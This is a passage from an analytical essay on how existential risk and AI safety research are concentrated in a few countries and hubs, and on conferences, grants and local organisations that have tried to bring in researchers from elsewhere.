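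Hong and Page's model also assumes that people agree on what a better solution would be and differ only in how they search for it. It therefore supports inviting an epidemiologist and an anthropologist to work on the same problem, but gives much less support to inviting people with different values, who may disagree about what the problem is. Cremer and Kemp's other argument, that people who will bear a risk should have a say in it, does not depend on accuracy and is a better reason for including people with different values.

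### The 2023 workshop and its statement

The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER held a workshop on pluralism in existential risk studies from 11 to 14 May 2023. Pluralism here is the view that the field should contain several methods, ethical outlooks and definitions of existential risk. Eighteen participants signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). Its main author was Gideon Futerman, then at Oxford.

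The signatories argued that the field should pursue several approaches because the evidence is too sparse to justify a single one. They also thought that disagreement produces new ideas, that reducing risk takes broad political coalitions, and that nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right. The disciplines they considered neglected included anthropology, archaeology, sociology, and peace and conflict studies. They wanted the power to fund research to be spread across the community instead of held by a few donors.

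The signatories held a wide range of views and included both Anders Sandberg, a long-standing colleague of Bostrom's, and David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised longtermism. But half of them gave an affiliation in Oxford (four), Cambridge (three) or London (two). The others included Paul Edwards of Stanford, academics from Heidelberg and Bonn, and Mónica Ulloa Ruiz of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, who translated the statement into Spanish. All the signatories had also chosen to attend a workshop on pluralism, so their agreement that the field needs more of it has the same weakness as the summit poll.

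The signatories openly acknowledged that building such a community would take time and money from other work and require people with influence to give some of it up. It would also bring more conflict, and the field would be slower to agree on anything, including its priorities. That delay could be serious if a danger is only a few years away.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised three main objections. One was that the statement was too vague to disagree with, and it came with a request for lists of the neglected views that deserve another look and those that don't. Futerman replied that only a vague text could have won such varied signatures. He then gave his own examples, such as studying what makes societies vulnerable instead of listing threats, and building a political philosophy of existential risk on the ideas of the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. The objection is fair,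 because the statement names disciplines but no specific views, though Futerman's examples partly answer it.

Another reader thought that appeals for diversity favour one political outlook. He argued that if differences are a strength, the field should want more homophobes and Donald Trump supporters, but that the people who make these appeals really want more left-wing environmentalism. Futerman called this a misreading and pointed to the range of signatories. He agreed that the field would have to exclude some people, including racists, and that deciding where to stop was difficult. The statement offers no rule for deciding this. When someone else asked how to attract conservatives, Futerman said they would have a lot to contribute.

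The third objection came from a commenter familiar with CSER's internal discussions, who said that some dissenting schools are much more activist than others and crowd out the quieter ones. Outsiders associate CSER with one such school, although much of the centre is indifferent to it or disagrees with it. Futerman agreed that this was a problem and described himself as one of the loud ones. He hoped that spreading funding more widely would help, but confident speakers may win many small grants as easily as one large one.

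### Checking the claims with attendance data

Organisers could test several of these claims with records they already keep or could easily collect.

| Claim | Records needed | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers favour applicants who share the movement's views | Applicants' views, recorded where reviewers cannot see them, and the decisions | Who never applied |
| The summit's reading list shifted the poll | The time of each answer, and when each person read the memos | Whether the invitations had already settled the result |
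| A few disciplines dominate | Discipline and career stage of applicants, attendees and speakers | Which disciplines the field needs |
| Appeals for pluralism favour the left | Political views before and after a change in recruitment | Whether that balance is desirable |
| Loud dissenters crowd out quiet ones | Speaking slots and invitations by school of thought, over several years | Who kept silent in the discussions |

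The first would be easiest to test. If a tenth of the 3,460 applicants to EA Global in 2024 had held dissenting views, the centre would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of six percentage points between their acceptance rate and that of other applicants. Such a gap might still arise because dissenters know less about the movement or have less experience. To isolate the effect of the opinion itself, staff could write two versions of an application that differ only in the opinion expressed and give them to different reviewers.

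The summit poll is much harder to analyse because 59 answers are too few to show anything but a large effect of the reading list. For the next summit, the organisers could ask people outside the cluster the same questions, choosing them by a published rule, such as having recently written about AI risk. If both groups wanted more work on AI-enabled takeover, the complaint about the guest list would be much weaker.

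Attendance data cannot show whether varied groups judge better, as Cremer and Kemp claim. An organiser could test this by randomly assigning attendees to mixed groups or groups of similar people, asking each group to forecast events over the next year or two, such as disease outbreaks or new arms-control agreements, and scoring the results. Accurate forecasts would be only indirect evidence of good judgement about extinction, because nobody can build up a track record of predicting it.

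## How concentrated is the research, and does concentration help or harm it?

Jehn and colleagues point out that the field's conferences are held almost exclusively in the United States and the United Kingdom, which makes it hard for researchers elsewhere to take part. Open admission alone would not remove this barrier. Most of the published research comes from the same two countries, and a few hubs within them (cities or regions with much of a field's staff, funding and events) account for a large part of the work.

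### Counting the papers

Of the 3,437 documents in OpenAlex that mentioned either of the field's two main terms, Jehn and colleagues kept 1,105 for the final review.

The team linked documents by their shared references, a method called bibliographic coupling. They gave less weight to references that many documents cite, so that a few famous texts would not make unrelated papers look similar. If *n* documents cite a work, it adds 1/*n* to the strength of the link between any two of them. Suppose two papers both cite Bostrom's 2002 article, which 200 documents in the collection cite, and a report on seaweed farming that no other document cites. The strength of their link is 1/200 + 1/2 = 0.505, almost all of it from the seaweed report.

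Software then sorted the documents into clusters. The authors read titles and abstracts and discarded clusters on other subjects, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient. Ten clusters remained, including AI, climate change, pandemics, and food security after a catastrophe. Output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It dipped in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew, possibly because Covid-19 drew researchers away from their usual subjects.

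Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also had substantial shares, but few authors worked outside OECD countries. Sundaram and Mani found a similar pattern in Scopus, a commercial database, where the two leading countries accounted for 64.8% of publications, other European countries for 38.8%, South America for 3.4% and Africa for 1.1%. These shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because a paper can have authors in several countries. The two results are not fully independent, since both teams used English search terms and Sundaram belonged to both.

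About 75% of the authors in the OpenAlex data were men, and none of the ten most prolific were women. The team used software that guesses gender from first names, which is accurate enough to show a gap this large. The food security cluster had the highest proportion of men, at around 85%, while the pandemics and biotechnology clusters were close to even.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger of ALLFED had the most publications. Many of the other prolific authors worked at one of those organisations, at CSER, or at the Future of Humanity Institute before it closed. A small group of people wrote most of the papers in the food security and foundational texts clusters, while the other clusters had many more authors for their size.

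Sundaram and Mani's list of institutions is geographically similar. Of the 14 university centres they list as covering existential risk, 11 are American and the other three are in Stockholm, Copenhagen and Hamburg.

### What the search misses

The search found only documents that use the field's vocabulary. It missed a study Jehn co-wrote on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, because the study mentions neither search term. Researchers at the University of Helsinki study food shocks large enough to qualify as global catastrophes, but they rarely appear in the field's literature because they describe their work differently. Leaving out such groups makes research on these dangers look more British and American than it is.

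The English search terms probably have the same effect. A Brazilian economist who writes in Portuguese about the collapse of world trade could be missing even if she uses the Portuguese equivalent of "global catastrophic risk". If she writes in English but cites mostly Brazilian work, her paper may still be excluded, because the team removed documents that shared few references with the others.

If the 60% share applies to the 1,105 documents in the review, about 663 came from the United States and the United Kingdom. The share would fall to half only if the search had missed 221 relevant papers from other countries, one for every five documents it found. That is possible, but even then two countries with about 5% of the world's population would have produced half the literature.

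Counting posts on web forums, by contrast, would probably increase the American share. Much technical work on AI appears only on these forums, and many of the people who write there live in or around San Francisco.

Experts can also overlook work in distant places. Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on existential or global catastrophic risk. But their appendix lists two Asian university institutes mainly dedicated to the subject: a graduate school for "human survivability" in Kyoto and a centre for philosophy and the future of humanity at Peking University.

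### Where AI safety researchers work

AI safety has grown enough to need separate figures. By one count from September 2025, around 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. The table groups the ten largest technical organisations in that count by headquarters location.

| Headquarters | Organisations and estimated safety staff | Total |
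|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Anthropic (40); METR, which tests what AI systems can do (31); Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models (29); MATS (20); Stanford's Center for AI Safety (20); Constellation, a research centre (18) | 158 (53%) |
| United Kingdom | The government's AI Security Institute (50); Google DeepMind (30); Apollo Research (19) | 99 (33%) |
| No single location | Apart Research, which runs research programmes online (40) | 40 (13%) |

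Headquarters are a crude guide to where researchers work, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have staff on both sides of the Atlantic. The estimates are also rough. The count listed 10 staff at a centre in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at 18 and objected that many Chinese groups were missing. The count covers organisations that work on AI safety, so it also leaves out researchers who do similar work in ordinary computer science departments.

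China's share of the research is much larger in publication data than in the headcount. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, examined the most-cited tenth of AI safety articles from each year and found that 44% had authors at American institutions, 18% at Chinese ones and 17% at European ones. The only Chinese technical group in the headcount is at Peking University, and it accounts for 10 of the 645 people listed.

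The ranking of institutions in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* differs even more from the headcount. Tsinghua University in Beijing comes first, ahead of Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. Of the top ten institutions, seven are American, two are Chinese, one is in Singapore and none is British. The observatory defines AI safety broadly, so many of the researchers it counts may never have thought about human extinction. Its figures cover only English-language articles, so China's share could be higher.

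London and the Bay Area therefore dominate the community that calls itself AI safety and attends its conferences. They are less dominant in the fast-growing research on how to make AI systems reliable. In 2019 the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety, 5 of them with a link to one of the field's dedicated organisations or funders. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, they had accepted 999. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had such a link. An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the numbers are approximate, but classification errors could not explain so large a change. Researchers without such a link may still live in Berkeley or London.

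### Why the pattern persists

Oxford became a hub because Bostrom already worked there, and Cambridge because Rees did. San Francisco and London attracted AI safety researchers because the companies building advanced AI were there. Several things help keep a hub in place once it exists.

Concentration makes it easier for researchers who live near a large funder to apply for money. Open Philanthropy, based in San Francisco, is credited in 120 of the AI safety papers accepted at those three conferences since 2019. The next two philanthropic funders are credited in 10 and 8. A researcher in Berkeley can meet a large funder's staff at a talk or through a colleague and learn what they want to support before writing an application. A researcher in Jakarta can send the same application, but without that conversation she may spend weeks on a proposal the funder was never going to support.

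Hiring works in a similar way. Most fellowships select for research skill, so people who want to manage an organisation or run its programmes often find a first job through someone they know. Employers want them to understand the field's current disagreements, which people learn about partly from colleagues over lunch. An employer who advertises worldwide may still choose a local candidate, who has had more chances to learn what the job requires.

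Policy work is concentrated near governments. GovAI, a British research organisation that advises decision-makers on AI, held fellowships in both Washington and London for the first time in 2025. Its annual report for that year announces plans for a larger presence in Washington. The European Union's AI Office in Brussels had about 50 staff in the 2025 headcount, more than any other group working on governance. Some government posts are open only to citizens or people with a security clearance, so even an expert who is willing to move may not be eligible.

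Visa rules make it harder for people from abroad to join a hub. The United States issues at most 85,000 new visas a year under the main scheme for skilled workers, and usually chooses among applicants by lottery. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, but AI companies are not. A company can avoid the lottery by hiring someone who is already allowed to work in the country.

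Travel costs and language matter earlier, when someone is deciding whether to enter the field. A student in London can attend an evening talk for the price of a train ticket and never go back if it bores her. A student in Lagos has to rely on English material online to find out whether the subject interests her, or apply for a grant and a visa to attend a weekend conference.

These causes strengthen each other, so concentration can increase even if nobody prefers it. A funder opens an office near the people it supports, graduates move there to be near the funder, and the next organisation chooses the same city because it wants to hire those graduates.

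### What researchers gain from being close together

The best evidence that clusters make people more productive comes from inventors. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, the economist Enrico Moretti (2021) used patents to follow 109,846 inventors in the United States between 1971 and 2007. Productive people might choose to live in large clusters, so he compared the same inventors before and after they moved. Those who moved to a city with more inventors in their field then produced more patents, and other inventors cited their patents more often.

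He also looked at Rochester, New York, where digital photography ruined the camera company Kodak. The city's cluster of inventors shrank by about half after 1996. Inventors at companies outside photography then became about a fifth less productive than comparable inventors elsewhere. Few of them had a direct stake in cameras, so the loss of nearby inventors is a plausible explanation, although the city's general decline may have contributed.

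Moretti's main estimate is an elasticity of about 0.067, so an inventor's output is proportional to *S*^0.067, where *S* is the size of the cluster. Doubling a cluster raises each member's output by about 5%, and moving from a cluster of 20 people to one of 400 raises it by about 22%.

That is a large gain for the researcher, but a funder also has to consider the cost. If a post in San Francisco cost 50% more than the same post in a cheaper city with 20 colleagues, the funder could employ three people in the cheaper city for the same money as two in San Francisco. The two would produce as much as about 2.4 people in the cheaper city, so the funder would do better to employ the three. If the San Francisco post cost only 10% more, the larger cluster would be the better choice.

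The same elasticity suggests that one enormous hub is only slightly better than several large ones. Splitting a cluster of 400 into two clusters of 200 would lower each person's output by less than 5%. Scattering the 400 people one to a city would lower it by about a third, if the formula still holds at that extreme. Moretti estimates that spreading inventors equally among American cities would reduce the country's total patents by about 11%. A field that lost 11% of its output per person this way would need about 12% more researchers of the same quality to make up the loss.

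These calculations assume that existential risk research works like patenting, which is uncertain. Inventors in a large cluster have thousands of colleagues and can change employers easily, while researchers on volcanic winters may have only a handful of specialist colleagues worldwide. Moretti's data also end in 2007, before most people could share documents and hold video calls with colleagues abroad. On the other hand, patents leave out much of what a hub might offer, such as an experienced colleague nearby who can warn a young researcher before she spends six months on a bad question.

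The Harvard experiment supports part of this argument, because people in a hub meet possible collaborators every week, not just on one arranged evening. But the effect came almost entirely from people in the same clinical area, so a hub may do more to help AI specialists find one another than to introduce them to epidemiologists.

The other main argument for hubs is access to decision-makers, but the evidence for it is weaker. The British government created its AI Security Institute in London, which already had many AI safety researchers, and the institute became one of their largest employers. This makes it easier for researchers in London to explain findings to officials who can act on them. GovAI's plans for Washington show that experienced people think being there is worth the cost. But nobody appears to have compared the influence of similar organisations in and outside capitals. The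 organisations that move to Washington may also be the ones already most interested in policy.

Closeness can also do harm, because researchers who expect to work for an AI company, or whose friends do, may be slower to criticise it. But it gives them a better idea of what the company is doing, and an outsider without that knowledge may criticise the wrong thing.

### Harms to people, governments and the research

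*Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (Sundaram, Maas and Beard, 2022), to which Jehn and colleagues refer readers for the consequences of concentration, connects the field's lack of diversity to questions of representation and accountability. It asks how diverse the field is and how greater diversity could help it, and explores why different people might respond differently, without giving definitive answers. It treats the questions as urgent because the field has a growing chance to influence global action while many of the risks are also growing.

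The first possible harm is that the field loses able people. Some obstacles are directly documented. In 2024, for example, 360 people did not come to EA Global conferences after the organisers refused them travel support. We have no direct evidence of how much good work they would have done, but a study of mathematicians suggests that the loss could be large. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) compared people who had earned the same scores as teenagers at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries.

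Existential risk research probably loses people in the same way, since it has even fewer jobs in poor countries than mathematics does, but this is an inference from another field. Some of the Olympiad contestants may have left mathematics for more useful work. In AI safety, where experienced supervisors are scarce, another thousand capable applicants might not produce much more research.

Hubs recruit from abroad, which reduces the loss to the field but may increase the loss to the researcher's own country. If a Kenyan engineer moves to Berkeley, she can work on AI safety, but officials in Nairobi lose an expert they could consult.

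Jehn and colleagues argue that the concentration of research leaves many countries without direct access to expertise on global catastrophes. The lack of local researchers is well documented, but its effect on policy is mostly inferred. The United States passed a law on global catastrophic risk in 2022, which led RAND to assess six kinds of danger to the country, from AI to supervolcanoes. But the United States has a much larger government than most countries and might have done this with fewer researchers. A fairer test would compare similar countries with and without a research group, and check whether their national risk assessments include global catastrophes.

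A government can also read foreign research, much of which is free, though this works better for some questions than for others. The climate effects of a nuclear war don't depend on who calculates them, but a ministry in Mozambique that wants to know which crops to plant afterwards needs someone who understands the country's soils, seed supply and farmers.

The third possible harm is that researchers who live and work together come to share assumptions. Cremer and Kemp write that the field has yet to work out how researchers can avoid building their own values into risk analyses that affect people who do not share those values. The field's priorities differ from those of at least one international body, the United Nations. Of the publications that Jehn and colleagues found, about a quarter each year concern AI, and they think ecosystem collapse receives surprisingly little attention. They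 also cite an earlier study of the UN's digital library, in which nuclear war accounted for 69% of the mentions of existential hazards.

It is harder to show that geography caused the difference. Many of the field's founders were interested in AI and would probably have written about it wherever they lived. Nuclear war has its own research community, so specialists in existential risk may reasonably leave it to others. The United Nations' priorities may also be wrong, since its documents go back to 1945 and most predate any serious concern about AI.

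There is better evidence that a few leading researchers can hold back new ideas. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. Their collaborators published less in the affected subjects, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The eminent scientists may not have blocked anyone on purpose, since outsiders may have preferred not to compete with them. Existential risk studies has few famous authors and even fewer grant-makers, so it could easily have the same problem. But the study was about dominance by individuals, who can discourage distant rivals as well as nearby ones, so it doesn't show whether geographic concentration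 is harmful.

Dependence on a few institutions is the best documented of the four harms. One Oxford faculty's decisions were enough to close the Future of Humanity Institute. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Researchers in several countries had planned around that money, so having staff in different places would not have protected them. The same applies to AI safety, where one philanthropic funder supports far more papers than any other. Open Philanthropy funded even the study by Jehn and colleagues that recommends more geographic diversity.

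Geographic concentration also makes the research vulnerable to nuclear war. The United States and the United Kingdom both have nuclear weapons and would be likely targets, so a war could destroy many of the places where people have studied how to survive one. Some experts work further away, such as Denkenberger, who teaches at a university in New Zealand and works largely on how to feed people after a nuclear war.

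## What has brought in people from outside the hubs?

A researcher in Nairobi or Lima can miss a conference in London because the flight costs too much, her visa comes too late, or nobody told her about it. Organisers and funders have tried four remedies, each of which lowers only some of these barriers.

| Remedy | What it makes easier | Who bears the cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
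| Putting the event online | Attending without a fare, a visa or days away | Organisers, who can spend very little | Time zones, and the difficulty of getting to know people |
| Holding it in another region | Attending from nearby | Visitors from the hubs, who fly further | Travel from everywhere else |
| Travel grants and help with visas | Attending from anywhere, for a chosen few | Funders, person by person | Time away, and visa refusals |
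| Setting up a local organisation | Finding colleagues, training and sometimes a job | Funders, year after year | Dependence on those funders |

Most of the evidence about conferences comes from other fields, such as astronomy, software and nutrition. Researchers in those fields face the same travel costs, but they already belong to an established profession. Someone in Lima who could do good work on existential risk may not know the field exists, so cheaper travel might help her less than it helps them.

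### Online events

The Cool Stars astronomy conference met in Boston in 2018 and online in March 2021. *How to organize an online conference* (Günther, Davenport and colleagues, 2021) reports that about as many North Americans took part online as in Boston, but four times as many Europeans. Attendance from South America, Africa and Asia, especially India, also rose sharply from a low level. Europe has many well-funded astronomers, so Günther and colleagues suggest that limited travel budgets, teaching and childcare had kept many of them away from Boston.

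The online meeting had 1,200 registrations, some of them duplicates, and between 350 and 550 people were on the video call at any one time. The organisers spent $600, all of it on a website where people move avatars around a virtual hall and talk to whoever is nearby. Joining a free call takes much less commitment than travelling to Boston, so the extra European attendees may have got less out of it than they would have in person.

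Three other annual conferences, on machine learning, astronomy and membrane science, moved online in 2020 and had audiences 40 to 120% larger than usual. Attending one in person had cost African scientists, on average, between 80 and 250% of their country's annual GDP per person, compared with about 3% for Americans.

Time zones were the most common complaint about Cool Stars. Sessions ran through the afternoon on the American east coast, the middle of the night in Asia and Australia. The membrane conference also held its talks live, and attendance fell by 62% from Asia while doubling from Europe. The machine-learning conference released most of its talks as recordings, and its attendance rose in every region.

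Free online access doesn't help people who never hear about the event. *Maintaining scientific discourse during a global pandemic*, a report on an online astronomy conference in 2020, says the organisers filled all 300 places their Zoom licence allowed but could not identify any participants from Africa. The *ICFP 2020 Post-Conference Report* (2021), on a computer science conference that also moved online, gives the continents of 971 participants, of whom 15 were in South America and none were in Africa.

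The Agriculture, Nutrition and Health Academy, a network of more than 5,000 researchers, practitioners and policymakers, did much better. It held its annual conference in Ethiopia, Nepal, Ghana and India before going online in 2020. *Can virtual events achieve co-benefits for climate, participation, and satisfaction?* (Yates, Kadiyala and colleagues, 2022) reports between 297 and 397 attendees at each in-person conference and 914 online. About 430 of the 914 were in low-income or lower-middle-income countries, compared with at most about 300 in any earlier year. The online conference could draw on an audience that the network had spent four years building in Africa and Asia.

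Going online made the conference more accessible to people in those poorer countries, but their share of attendees fell to 47%, from between 58 and 75%, because attendance from richer countries quadrupled. This is a good result for an organiser who mainly wants to spread knowledge, but one who wants a different group of people to lead the discussion would need to do more than move online.

Informal contact also declined. Yates and colleagues report that participation in social events, relative to attendance, fell to 14% of the earlier average. Their published totals imply at least 16%, which is still a large fall. After the membrane conference, 96% of survey respondents said they preferred to network in person.

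AI safety researchers had a similar experience at the Virtual AI Safety Unconference in May 2024. According to HorizonOmega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*, 400 people registered, about 145 joined the chat server and between 60 and 100 took part in sessions. The 19 survey respondents had made an average of 1.8 lasting contacts each, compared with about ten new connections at EAGxAmsterdam. The two surveys defined a connection differently, and 19 responses is a very small sample. The organisers also blame their matching software, which worked poorly because the registration form had asked too little about each person, so a better form might have narrowed the gap.

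People who could never have attended a conference in person gain from an online one even if they make only one or two new contacts. In a survey after a 2021 conference on placebo research, *Integration of virtual platforms for enhanced conference experience* found that over a third of respondents could take part only because the conference was online.

The organisers of an online photonics conference in January 2020 set up local sites where people could watch the talks together, and about half of the participants attended that way. A university group in Lagos could similarly watch a panel from Cambridge and discuss it afterwards. This would cost little, but it would need a local organiser and enough interested people to fill a room.

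### Holding the conference somewhere else

*The Future of Software Engineering Conferences* (Blincoe, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) reports that usually only one or two researchers from New Zealand attend the main international conferences in the field. A software conference held in Auckland in 2025 drew 26, who made up 13% of the participants. Flights from New Zealand often cost more than NZ$3,000 to the United States and NZ$5,000 to Europe, and the journey can take over 20 hours. The main conferences also tend to fall during New Zealand's teaching terms. The Auckland event was a different conference from those in the comparison, but its location very likely made a substantial difference.

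The other 174 or so participants had to travel to New Zealand. Flying an extra 24 New Zealanders to the United States at NZ$3,000 each would have cost NZ$72,000, or about NZ$410 per visitor. If travelling to New Zealand cost the visitors, on average, over NZ$410 more than travelling to a conference nearer home, grants for the New Zealanders would have been cheaper. But New Zealanders with grants would still face a 20-hour journey, and lecturers would still need someone to take their classes. A conference in Auckland is also easier for Australians to reach, and the New Zealanders who attend can bring their students.

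The local share was much higher in Kathmandu in 2017, where 226 of the nutrition network's attendees, or 57%, were from Nepal. Participants from the host country paid no fee. But attendees came from only 23 countries, compared with 36 or 37 in the other in-person years. Moving a conference once mostly helps people near the new venue.

Since 2023 the three main software engineering conferences have rotated so that each year one is in North America, one in Europe and one elsewhere. In the first four years, the conferences held elsewhere were in Brazil (twice), South Korea and Australia. Blincoe and colleagues point out that this third region contains most of the world. A conference on existential risk that meets every second year would take even longer to cover that region.

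Organisers who want to track their progress need to choose their measure carefully. DivinAI, a European Commission project that monitors AI conferences, borrows one from ecology. Hupont, Gómez and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Diversity of AI Conferences*, explain that it applies the Shannon index to the countries of speakers, authors and organisers. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people from country *i*, the index is

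*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

The diversity index rises with the number of countries and with how evenly people are spread among them. If a conference in Boston has 100 Americans and ten people from each of ten other rich countries, its index is 1.84. If the conference moves to Kathmandu and attracts 160 Nepalis and four people from each of the same ten countries, the index drops to 0.96. The conference would look about half as diverse, even though most of the attendees could not have afforded to go to Boston. A plain count of attendees by country would be more useful.

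A few meetings on catastrophic risk have taken place outside the usual countries. On 14 and 15 February 2024, about 80 people attended what the organisers called the first conference on global catastrophic risks for Spanish speakers, at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. *Reflecting on the First Conference on Global Catastrophic Risks for Spanish Speakers* reports that every session was in Spanish. This removed a language barrier that travel grants and video links would have left in place.

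More than 30 Latin American specialists in AI, public policy and ethics met at the British embassy in Mexico City on 2 September 2025. Their main conclusion was that the region's risks do not come from training AI models, according to PROSIC (2025), a research programme at the University of Costa Rica. Much AI safety research in London and San Francisco concerns how companies train models, so the participants were not simply repeating the hubs' priorities.

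In Asia, the New Delhi event on AI in February 2026 and the Singapore conference on mirror life that September were closer to the hubs' own programmes. Both were easier for people in the region to attend, but their subjects came from outside it.

Researchers on existential risk could also go to meetings that people in other regions already attend, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute did with American risk analysts in 2016. One such meeting is the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual machine learning gathering in Africa. In the *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026), its trustees describe the past year as one of their most ambitious and commit to explaining what difference the Indaba makes. A session there on catastrophic risk would reach African AI researchers who might never apply to a conference on the subject.

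### Fares and visas

The computer science conference that moved online in 2020 was originally planned for New Jersey. Its organisers asked participants what would have stopped them from attending in person. According to the *ICFP 2020 Post-Conference Report*, 205 people mentioned money, 159 mentioned time, 69 preferred not to travel to the United States or New Jersey, and 39 mentioned difficulty getting a visa.

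Visas look like a minor problem in those figures partly because four-fifths of the participants lived in North America or Europe, and many of them would not have needed one. If all 39 people were among the 172 participants from Asia and South America, visas were an obstacle for at least 23% of that group. The survey also missed anyone who had given up on international conferences and did not hear about the online one.

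Travel grants address the most common obstacle, which is cost. The nutrition network paid for more than 130 speakers from low-income settings to travel to its conferences. It also charged fees of only $50 to $75, mainly to people from rich countries. In 2026, members paid $1,280 for early registration at one major software conference and a two-day event alongside it. When fees are that high, a grant that covers only the flight may leave a researcher to find more than half of the money herself.

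Organisers could measure what grants achieve by comparing recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out, as Thomas-Walters proposes for fellowships. They would need to check which applicants attended without a grant, perhaps with an employer's money.

Money cannot always solve a visa problem. Blincoe and colleagues note that visa problems are worst for researchers who are not citizens or permanent residents of the country where they live, which is often true of doctoral students. An Indian student in Auckland, for example, may have to apply from New Zealand, where she has no family and only a temporary right to stay. Blincoe and colleagues recommend sending invitation letters much earlier, paying visa fees and choosing host countries that are easier to enter.

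In June 2025 the United States barred entry to most nationals of twelve countries, seven of them in Africa. Under such a rule, an early invitation letter is of little use to a Sudanese researcher, who can attend only if the conference is online or in another country. This is a reason for organisers not to rely on grants alone.

### Organisations that stay after the conference

A visiting conference lasts a few days, but a local organisation can train people and advise officials from one year to the next. Three such organisations work in Spanish-speaking countries, Brazil and Kenya.

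Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, now the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), began in February 2023. It grew out of a pilot project in Spain and proposes policies on global catastrophic risk to governments in Spanish-speaking countries. When it was recruiting its first staff, it was seeking another $733,000 to cover its work in 2023. At one later point, it had enough money to last until May and needed only $10,000 for each further month, or about $120,000 for a year.

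Despite its small team, ORCG lists four reports and four academic articles from its early work. It also contributed to Argentina's disaster-reduction plan for 2024 to 2030. According to ORCG, a technical commission working on the plan included the organisation's chapter on extreme food catastrophes in its manual. This is a specific result that readers can check, though it does not mean that Argentina has stored seeds or tested an emergency plan.

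Argentina is a good country for this work. An ORCG study found that it could feed itself and keep exporting large amounts of food to its neighbours in a nuclear winter if farmers and officials adapted early enough.

Condor Camp began as a residential summer programme in which Brazilian students discuss existential risk. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197, and Good Ventures' *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* records another $652,465, for a total of more than $950,000 from one funder. The organisation behind it also ran a camp in South Africa in November 2024, and its director, Medina, has published the results for the 24 participants.

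Eight of the 24 participants later applied for entry-level positions in AI safety. All eight passed the first screening, and two reached later stages. Six participants were building up AI safety activity locally, and they founded the first AI safety groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two participants had worked on evaluations for the British government's AI Security Institute through a group in Cape Town. Nobody knows how many would have done these things anyway, but the new university groups are better evidence of the camp's effect than its rating of 4.71 out of 5.

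Between the surveys before and after the camp, the number of participants who saw their lack of knowledge as a barrier to working in AI safety fell from 15 to 8, while the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. Students had learned more about the field, probably including how few people in South Africa could pay them to work in it.

By 2026 Cape Town had its own research fellowship. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that AI Safety South Africa led the project with the University of Cape Town and other partners. The foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems and people, helped fund the fellowship and oversaw the research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had contributed to Stanford's initiative, also contributed. A fellowship gives a paid start to a few of the students who worry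 about funding, though most will still need a job when it ends.

### Do the people stay?

A local programme may still worsen the loss of experts to the hubs if its best students take fellowships abroad and never come back.

The careers of people connected with the ILINA Program, which supports African research on AI governance and safety, show how people from outside the hubs can enter the field. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) had five co-authors, three of them connected with ILINA. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the programme, was a doctoral student at Cambridge. Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a former ILINA fellow, was taking a master's degree at Harvard. Raqda Sayidali was an undergraduate at Strathmore University in Nairobi and a researcher at ILINA.

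Three co-authors are not a representative sample of ILINA's alumni, and people with foreign connections may be more likely to publish with a Canadian think tank, as these three did. But Abungu's case shows that moving to a hub need not end someone's work in their home country. He can introduce fellows in Kenya to researchers in Cambridge and explain to those researchers what they have overlooked. DivinAI, which assigns people to countries by affiliation, would count him as British.

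Programmes could settle the question by recording where each graduate lives and works after two and five years, and whether those abroad still supervise, fund or advise people at home. A country can benefit from ten graduates who leave if three of them keep up this support, but if all ten lose touch, the programme has mainly helped the hubs to recruit.

### Whose questions do they study?

Local organisations may also end up studying what people in the hubs want studied. ORCG has worked on both local and hub priorities. It surveyed biosafety professionals in nine Latin American countries about their needs, and they put training and stronger regulation first. Its AI work in 2024 was largely about Europe, including the European Union's AI Act and the use of European supercomputers. These subjects matter to Spain but are less obviously urgent for Colombia or Peru.

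Funding may explain some of the difference. ORCG reported at the end of 2024 that it had money for its AI projects through 2025 but was short of funding for other areas. Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy had supported the AI work. These funders can affect a small organisation's agenda without telling it what to think, because staff will spend more time on the projects that pay their salaries.

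ILINA has shifted its fellowship topics toward African policy. For 2025, it invited research on preventing biological attacks with advanced AI and on making governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. A later call lists African AI policymaking first, including evidence on how AI affects African countries. ILINA still wants policies that serve the aims of AI safety, the hubs' main concern, but it now asks applicants to start from the decisions that African officials have to make.

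Abungu and colleagues argue that these countries have reasons of their own to care about highly capable AI, by which they mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expect the effects to be worse where state institutions are weak, armed conflict is common or the economy depends on cheap labour. They give six reasons:

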